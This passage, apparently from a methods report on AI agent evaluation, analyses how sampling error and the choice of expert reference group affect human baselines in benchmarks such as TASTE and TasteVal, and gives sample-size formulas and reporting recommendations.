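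The choice of human reference group matters even more than the margin. All 48 participants averaged 4.2 points on RPC and 3.2 on Secrets. The three commercial models that fell short of the top ten on RPC beat this overall average by 1.0 point on RPC (95% interval about 0.1 to 1.9) and by 1.8 points on Secrets (1.3 to 2.4). These are calculations from the published group scores. One could truthfully report that the models lose to humans on RPC or that they beat them, depending on the reference group.

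The top ten people were selected using the same attempts, so their scores partly reflect luck and would probably be somewhat lower on an equivalent program. This makes the standard harder for the agents to meet. But the two programs were public before some of the models were trained, which may have helped the agents. The three strongest models were non-inferior on these two programs, within a margin of one point. This result doesn't extend to professional reverse engineers or to larger programs.

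### One published method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the agents lost. The agents had to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agent result achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, even though the agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

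As in ResearchGym, the human baseline is a single result that its authors presumably published because it was good.

Nobody has measured how many research teams with this problem and budget would have found no improvement. If nineteen out of twenty would have found none, an agent with 15% of SDPO's gain would be ahead of 95% of the teams, even though it fell far short of the published method. The test therefore supports the claim that these agents did not match this piece of human research, but it doesn't show that they did worse than a typical researcher would have.

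Selection makes the comparison much more informative when the agent wins, because an agent that invents something better than SDPO under these conditions has beaten a result that was probably well above average.

### Agreement among ten safety researchers

In the fifth comparison, the human score measures agreement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026; unrelated to TasteVal) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, first alone, then revised their scores after discussing them with a partner. Each of the benchmark's 92 questions asks which of two proposals is better. The "correct" answer is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

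The best model, Claude Fable 5, gave the "correct" answer 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing.

The 77% comes from a simulated researcher. Baig and colleagues simulated one because often only the person behind the "correct" answer had scored both proposals in a pair. For each proposal, they drew a score from one of two researchers who had not discussed it with that person. The proposal with the higher score counted as the human choice, which was "correct" 77.4% of the time on 85 pairs. The other seven pairs ended in ties.

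Other reasonable calculations put the human score for the same ten people anywhere from 70% to 83%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten pairs, and the estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which surplus pairs they dropped.

Only six of these ten people supplied any "correct" answers, and one of them supplied 38 of the 92. The answers therefore represent the taste of about 3.5 equally active researchers, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If a different person had supplied the most answers, both the models' scores and the human score could have been different.

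The models' published intervals extend about ten points either way and cover only the limited number of pairs. If all pairs were independent, the interval for Fable 5's shortfall would run from 4 to 31 points. But the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, so one unusual proposal can affect up to ten answers. If this overlap leaves the pairs worth fewer than about 55 independent ones, the interval includes zero. (These are calculations from the two percentages, and they ignore the sampling of researchers.)

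Most of the gap may also come from how the models judged the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same research question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different questions, so to end up at 60% overall it must have been right on only about four of the 18. Baig and colleagues found that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, which the researchers were told to disregard. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points.

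A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement estimates that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion. This matches the published schedule, which allowed 90 minutes of solo work and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. The commenter thinks the models also had too few resources.

Fable 5 probably agreed with these researchers less than they agreed with one another after a quick reading. The evidence that this holds for AI safety researchers in general is weak, because all ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre.

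### The five claims side by side

| Comparison | People behind the human score | What the published error covers | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | One pair | Nothing about other researchers | Nine agents outscored one pair's tuning of existing methods, with far more time |
| Chen and colleagues | 28 researchers, with one to seven ideas per failure | Differences between seven failures, including much of the chance in who proposed what | Agents with about 150 scored attempts beat untested written ideas |
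| Doria and colleagues | Top 10 of 48 for each program | The ten selected people and the agents' runs | Three models are within one point of the top ten on two small programs |
| Owen and Bye | The authors of one successful paper | Nothing about other researchers | Agents fell far short of one published method |
| Baig and colleagues | Ten researchers, of whom six supplied the answers | The number of pairs | The best model probably agrees with these researchers less than they agree with one another |

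### Large gaps

The 0.74 gap between the agents' score of 0.97 and the Anthropic pair's 0.23 is large enough that statistics are hardly needed to conclude that the agents beat the average pair of researchers. If pairs' scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval around a single score extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. The interval around 0.23 would therefore reach 0.97 only if the standard deviation between pairs were at least 0.38 (0.74/1.96).

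That would be a very large spread. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only if half of the pairs score 0 and the other half score 1. The actual spread among pairs who tune existing methods for a week is probably much smaller, since most of the methods the researchers tuned ended up around 0.2.

The argument also works if scores don't follow a bell curve. If the average pair scored 0.97, pairs would fall short of a perfect score of 1 by 0.03 on average. At most 3.9% of them could then fall short by 0.77 or more, as this pair did, because a larger share would by itself push the average shortfall above 0.03 (0.03/0.77 = 3.9%). This assumes the pair was drawn at random and no pair can score above 1. If scores up to 1.05 were possible, the limit would be about 10%.

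The size of the gap is much weaker evidence about the best pairs. One pair in ten might reach 0.98, as in the earlier example of the expert who spots a special method, and a study with a single pair would probably not include such a pair.

A large gap also does not make up for the unequal conditions in this study or in the one by Chen and colleagues, and testing more people under those conditions would not make them equal.

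What counts as a large gap also depends on the spread between experts, and some gaps that sound large are small by comparison. With METR's spread for working times, the interval around a single expert's time extends by a factor of 4.6 either way, so an agent that finishes a task in half that expert's time is still well inside it.

### Fast progress

The other objection is that errors in the human baseline don't matter for long, because agents improve so quickly. In a November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". On TasteVal, where Jaffe and Sherburn ranked the best model above the best of a few experts, the compute multiplier doubles about every three months.

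With steady exponential growth, an error in the human baseline moves the date at which agents overtake the experts by

shift = doubling time × log₂(error factor)

If the experts are twice as efficient as the baseline suggests, the agents need one more doubling to match them, and will do so three months later.

| Experts better than measured by a factor of | Delay with a three-month doubling time | Delay with a twelve-month doubling time |
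|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 12 months |
| 4.6 | 6.6 months | 26 months |

(These are calculations from the formula. The factor of 4.6 is the one for a single expert's working time.)

By this arithmetic, even the gap between a median expert and a very good one amounts to less than six months of progress, if efficiency varies as much as METR's working times. An expert at the 95th percentile would then be 3.6 times as efficient as the median expert (e to the power 1.645 × 0.78). Someone planning for the next five years can therefore accept a rough human baseline, as long as the trend continues.

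The objection is much weaker for decisions about the present. If a company wants to know whether an agent can take over its researchers' work this month, it doesn't help to know that one may be able to in three months. Several models can also be released in that time. If a safety rule takes effect once agents match experts, a twofold error in the baseline could make it apply to the wrong generation of models.

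It also depends on exponential growth on a scale without an upper limit. TASTE scores cannot exceed 100%, and of the models that Baig and colleagues tested in August 2026, all except Fable 5 scored within the range expected from guessing. A doubling time therefore has no clear meaning on TASTE, and nobody can yet calculate how much a human score of 70% instead of 83% could change the date when AI overtakes humans.

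Finally, when agents improve quickly on a benchmark, an error in the human baseline matters for less time, but only for the tasks in that benchmark. TasteVal's tasks can be scored quickly and reliably. If researchers are much further ahead of agents on problems that can't be scored this way, the three-month doubling time doesn't show when agents will catch up, because nobody has measured how fast agents are improving on those problems.

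## How many experts to recruit and what to report

An evaluator who wants a firmer verdict than these has to plan for it before recruiting experts. The number needed depends on the size of the lead being claimed. Five experts can be enough to establish a very large lead, but thirty may be too few for a small one.

### From the claim to a number

Suppose the claim is that an agent beats the average expert, and the agent makes so many runs that its own error is negligible. In a test at the 5% level, the observed lead has to exceed about 1.96 standard errors. If the true lead were exactly that large, the observed lead would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, known as 80% power, the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. The standard error is σ/√n, so

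n = (2.80 × σ / lead)²

*Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) uses the same sum of 1.96 and 0.84 in its sample size formulas for medical trials.

For leads of 2, 1 and 0.5 standard deviations, the formula gives 2, 8 and 32 experts. These numbers are too low because the formula uses 1.96 instead of the larger t multiplier. The noncentral t distribution gives 5, 10 and 34. The standard deviation here is the total spread of single attempts, including luck.

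| Claim | Agent's true position | Experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average expert | 30 points ahead | 5 |
| Better than the average expert | 15 points ahead | 10 |
| Better than the average expert | 7.5 points ahead | 34 |
| No more than 10 points behind | level | 16 |
| Within 10 points either way | level | 21 |

(These are calculations for 80% power, a spread of 15 points and an agent without error of its own.)

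Percentile claims require more experts. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution of expert scores, an agent has to beat 29 out of 29 experts to support a claim to the 90th percentile, and even an agent at the 99th percentile would do that only 75% of the time.

Agents' scores can be imprecise too. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, estimates that detecting one model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and that distinguishing between agents that use the same model takes roughly 39 to 113. But runs cost much less than expert attempts. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn paid an average of $9,123 per expert attempt, including salary at $119 an hour, and $282 per run of Opus 5.5. On a single task, a fixed budget gives the most precise estimate of the lead when the number of runs per expert equals the ratio of the agent's standard deviation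 to the experts', multiplied by the square root of the ratio of expert cost to run cost. If the standard deviations are equal, that is √(9,123/282), or between five and six runs per expert.

### More tasks or more experts per task

For an average over a whole benchmark, the evaluator can also spend money on new tasks. Suppose there are T tasks and n different experts attempt each one. Write σ_task for the standard deviation of the agent's true lead between tasks and σ_expert for the spread of single expert attempts on a task. Ignoring the agent's own noise,

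variance of the average lead = σ_task²/T + σ_expert²/(nT)

cost = T × (c_task + n × c_expert)

A budget B pays for B/(c_task + n × c_expert) tasks. Substituting this for T turns the variance into

(σ_task² + σ_expert²/n) × (c_task + n × c_expert) / B

When we multiply out the brackets, only two terms depend on n. One is n × c_expert × σ_task², which grows with n, and the other is c_task × σ_expert²/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of experts per task is

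n* = √(c_task × σ_expert² / (c_expert × σ_task²))

Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many measurements to take from each patient. In an example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, each patient costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The formula gives 3.74 measurements per patient. A trial taking four measurements per patient costs 8,400 units, compared with 12,180 for a trial taking one. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves that when new tasks cost nothing extra, an evaluator with a fixed number of agent runs should use every run on a new variant of the task.

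TasteVal is closer to the second case. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took about 30 hours to design and implement, which comes to $3,570 at $119 an hour. If the two spreads are equal, n* is √(3,570/9,123), or 0.63. Since this is below one, the evaluator should hire one expert per task and spend the rest of the budget on more tasks.

Equal spreads are a reasonable guess for TasteVal. (The corrected standard error of 0.37 for Opus 5.5 over seven tasks implies a standard deviation of 0.98 between the observed log multipliers. Removing the noise in a best-of-three baseline, 0.75 × 0.78, leaves about 0.79 for the tasks, close to METR's 0.78 for people. This ignores the noise in the model's runs.)

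At these prices, TasteVal's eight tasks and 24 expert attempts cost about $248,000. The same money could have bought other designs:

| Experts per task | Tasks | Expert attempts | Standard error of the average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 4.9 points |
| 2 | 11 | 22 | 5.5 points |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 6.1 points |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 7.3 points |

(These are calculations that assume both spreads are 15 points and different experts attempt each task.)

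The answer depends on prices. The biologists who provided the baseline for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, earned $200 per task and had at most five hours for each. At that rate, if a task still cost $3,570 to build, n* would be 4.2. Testing more models also raises the cost of a task, because every model has to attempt it. Six runs each by 20 models at $282 a run would add $33,840 per task, and n* would then be 2.0. TasteVal's minimum of two experts per task therefore looks more sensible for a benchmark that ranks 20 models than for a test of one.

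### What one expert per task gives up

The 19-task design gives the most precise average, but a claim about any single task would depend on one person.

With one attempt per task, the evaluator also can't separate the spread between experts from the differences between tasks. Without an estimate of that spread, the evaluator can't place the agent at a percentile of experts or work out how many people the next study needs. A best-of-two or best-of-three standard is also impossible, because it requires more than one attempt per task.

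This design also doesn't protect against baseliners giving up. If each task had only one attempt and people failed as often as METR's baseliners, almost half of the tasks might have no human completion time.

### Replicating some tasks

An evaluator can recover part of this by giving a second expert to a random subset of tasks. The $248,000 would pay for 15 tasks, six of them with two experts. The standard error of the average lead would be 5.2 points, slightly worse than the 4.9 for 19 tasks with one expert each. The six pairs provide six degrees of freedom for estimating the spread, so the estimate would usually fall between 0.45 and 1.55 times the true value, which is rough but much better than having none. The subset has to be random because a spread measured only on the most interesting tasks may not apply to the others.

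### Giving experts several tasks

Another option is a crossed design, in which the same people attempt several tasks. Researchers can use it to estimate how much general skill affects scores, but an unusually strong expert still raises the human score on every task they attempt.

If the variances are 81 for general skill and 144 for luck and fit, as before, the standard error from people is 3.4 points when 20 people attempt one task each. It rises to 3.9 when ten people attempt two tasks each, and to 4.8 when five people attempt four each. Assigning two tasks per person gives information about general skill with only a small increase in standard error, and it helps when suitable people are hard to find. It saves little money in a study like TasteVal, where most of the cost comes from the hours spent on each attempt.

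*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect among people who rate content. More raters were needed when its simulations accounted for the same raters judging several items. On a dataset of toxic comments, the best number per item rose from 9 to 20.

### Adding experts where the result is close

It is tempting to start with one expert per task and add more only where the agent seems to be losing narrowly. This biases the result. Suppose an agent always scores 50, experts also average 50 with a spread of 15, and the evaluator hires a second expert whenever the first one beats the agent, then averages the two. High human scores get diluted and low ones don't, so the human average comes out at about 47 and the agent appears to lead by three points. More tasks would not remove this lead. (This is a calculation for bell-shaped scores.)

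Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, offer a way to allocate expensive human attempts without this bias. They study whether a person and an agent working together beat either one alone, but the method also suits simpler comparisons. People first attempt every task in a small pilot, which shows where human results are hard to predict. The remaining tasks are then selected at random for human attempts, each with a known probability. That probability is higher where the result is less predictable and lower where an attempt costs more. It also rises for all tasks in a comparison if that comparison looks close.

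The analysis starts from a predicted human score for every task and corrects it where a person made an attempt. A correction on a task with a 20% chance of an attempt counts five times, to represent the similar tasks that nobody attempted. Khosravi and Huo prove that the usual limit on false claims still holds, but the gain in efficiency isn't guaranteed. When both of their comparisons were about equally hard, the method could do worse than one that considered only the variance.

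Whatever the method, the evaluator has to fix the stopping rule beforehand. If an evaluator tests for a difference after 5, 10, 15 and 20 experts and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 13% instead of 5%. Using a threshold of 1.8% at each of the four tests brings it back to 5%. (Both are standard results for a known spread.)

A safer approach is to look only at the spread in the first scores and use it to set the final number of experts. Trial statisticians call this an internal pilot. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that, in trials that recruit whole groups, nobody knows at what stage such an estimate is stable enough. Five experts are certainly too few, because the observed spread can easily be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.7 times the true one. The required number grows with the square of the spread, so a study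 that needs 34 experts could plan for 4 or for almost 100.

*PICon* (2026), which tests how consistently chatbots play a character, stopped recruiting for its human baseline when the statistics had stabilised. Its 63 participants arrived in five waves, and after each wave a t-test compared the enlarged group with the previous one. But the last two groups share 53 people, so their averages could hardly differ. If we treat the participants as independent, the last wave would have to move the average by almost seven times the typical amount to produce a significant result. Participants also recruited one another, which tends to bring in similar people and makes early stability even less informative.

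### Ten raters are not ten experts

*Building better AI benchmarks*, by Google researchers Korn and Welty (2026), examined a similar trade-off for people who label data. It used simulations based on datasets about toxicity, safety and similar subjects to estimate how many raters each item needs for a reproducible comparison of two models. The usual one, three or five raters were often too few, and reliable results often took more than ten. Adding items helped more than adding raters when the metric was agreement with the majority vote, but capturing the range of opinion required more raters. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

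Earlier studies also reached different answers about how many ratings to collect per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that for a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could be better than fewer. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), studies that rated each document once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

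Google's finding does not imply that every research task needs ten experts. In a toxicity benchmark, the raters' opinions are the answer key, so too few raters make the key unreliable. The finding is therefore much more relevant to TASTE, where a researcher's preference determines each "correct" answer, than to PaperBench or TasteVal, where the task has its own scoring rule and experts provide the score that agents are compared with. Too few experts make that human score noisy, but averaging over many tasks reduces the noise. Ten attempts per task would also have cost TasteVal about $730,000.

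### What to report

The checklist by Wei and colleagues covers human baselines as a whole. For sampling error, the following information matters most:

| What to publish | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| The expert population in the claim, with the time limit, tools and hardware | See whether the people and conditions match the claim |
| Where the experts came from, and how many applied, passed the screen, started and finished | Look for recruitment bias |
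| Every score, with an anonymous label for each person | Calculate the spread, try another baseline and see who attempted several tasks |
| Failed, abandoned and excluded attempts, with the hours spent | See how much leaving them out changes the baseline |
| The number of people on each task and the rule that combines their scores | Allow for a best-of-two standard on one task and a best-of-five on another |
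| What the interval resamples: people, tasks, runs or questions | Tell whether it covers other experts |
| The planned sample size, margin and stopping rule | Rule out choices that depended on the results |

Individual scores are the most useful item to report, and they are easy to publish. For example, they would have shown how the SlackBench interval was calculated. With only three experts, nearly everything fits in one sentence: "Three machine learning PhDs scored 35, 50 and 65, for an average of 50 (95% t interval for the population's average: 13 to 87)." Evaluators should check with the experts before publishing their scores, since a reader might be able to identify someone in such a small group.

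*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks for the number of participants, a measure of uncertainty for the human score, the resources that people could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Many publications omit these details. Of the 49 benchmarks with a human baseline in Kang and colleagues' audit, only one gave a time limit for the people. The results chart in *ABC-Bench* shows a 95% interval for each model but only a dashed line for the experts' average, so a reader could easily take the line for an exact threshold.

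### Leaderboards and budgets as substitutes

Public leaderboards avoid the cost of recruitment. But besides the doubts about who enters, they rarely show how long people worked, so we usually can't compare agents and people at equal effort. Solutions to public competitions may also be in an agent's training data. Jaffe and Sherburn require that no solutions to their tasks exist online, which rules out a public leaderboard for those tasks.

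Cost-based comparisons take effort into account. METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people's results catch up with an agent's. It suits problems where agents do better with little money and people do better with a lot. On four TasteVal tasks, however, Opus 5.5 consistently cost less than the people and did better, so Jaffe and Sherburn call its horizon "not well-defined" within the budgets they observed.

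Where a horizon exists, it still depends on an estimate of what people achieve for a given budget, and an error in that estimate can produce a larger error in the horizon. Suppose an agent's improvement is a√x and people's improvement is bx, where x is spending. The two are equal at x = (a/b)², so if people achieve twice as much per dollar as the evaluator thought, the true horizon is a quarter of the estimate. A horizon based on three experts is therefore no more reliable than a score based on three experts, and may be less so.

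### The case for no human baseline

Some evaluators report no human score. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gives none for MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks that require building a financial spreadsheet from scratch. Instead, it describes the tasks by difficulty level and by the estimated time a modeller with at least three years' experience would need, which is up to 33 hours. An agent passes a task if it answers all the questions correctly and breaks very few of the rules for a clear, maintainable spreadsheet. The best agent passes 16% of the tasks.

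There is a good argument for leaving out the human baseline. A bank that receives a spreadsheet with a wrong valuation has a problem whether or not the average analyst would have made the same mistake. The work can be judged by what the task requires, and a noisy average of three analysts would add little to that. Leaving people out also avoids every sampling problem described so far.

But the 16% then shows only how far the best agent is from a very high standard. One of the tasks has 130 questions and an estimated build time of nine hours, and professionals might often get at least one answer wrong. The best agent would be nearly as good as professionals who passed 20% of the tasks, but far behind professionals who passed 90%. The time estimates don't show how often professionals would succeed. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real requests from scientists, states that without expert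 scores "the absolute distance from human performance is unknown".

Even imperfect human scores can make results easier to interpret. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its results on six chemistry and biology benchmarks only with those of other Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) added expert scores, which showed the model ahead of the experts on three benchmarks and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The expert scores are more useful than a comparison with other Gemini models for judging whether a model could give a novice expert-level help with a weapon.

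*STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts a missing baseline if the report explains why one would be infeasible or uninformative. A small baseline would probably be feasible for MBABench-2.0. Suppose ten professionals each attempted a different task, chosen at random, and eight passed. The Clopper–Pearson interval for professionals' pass rate would run from 44% to 97%, well above the best agent's 16%. If only two passed, the interval would run from 3% to 56%, and the evaluator could not tell whether professionals or the agent did better.
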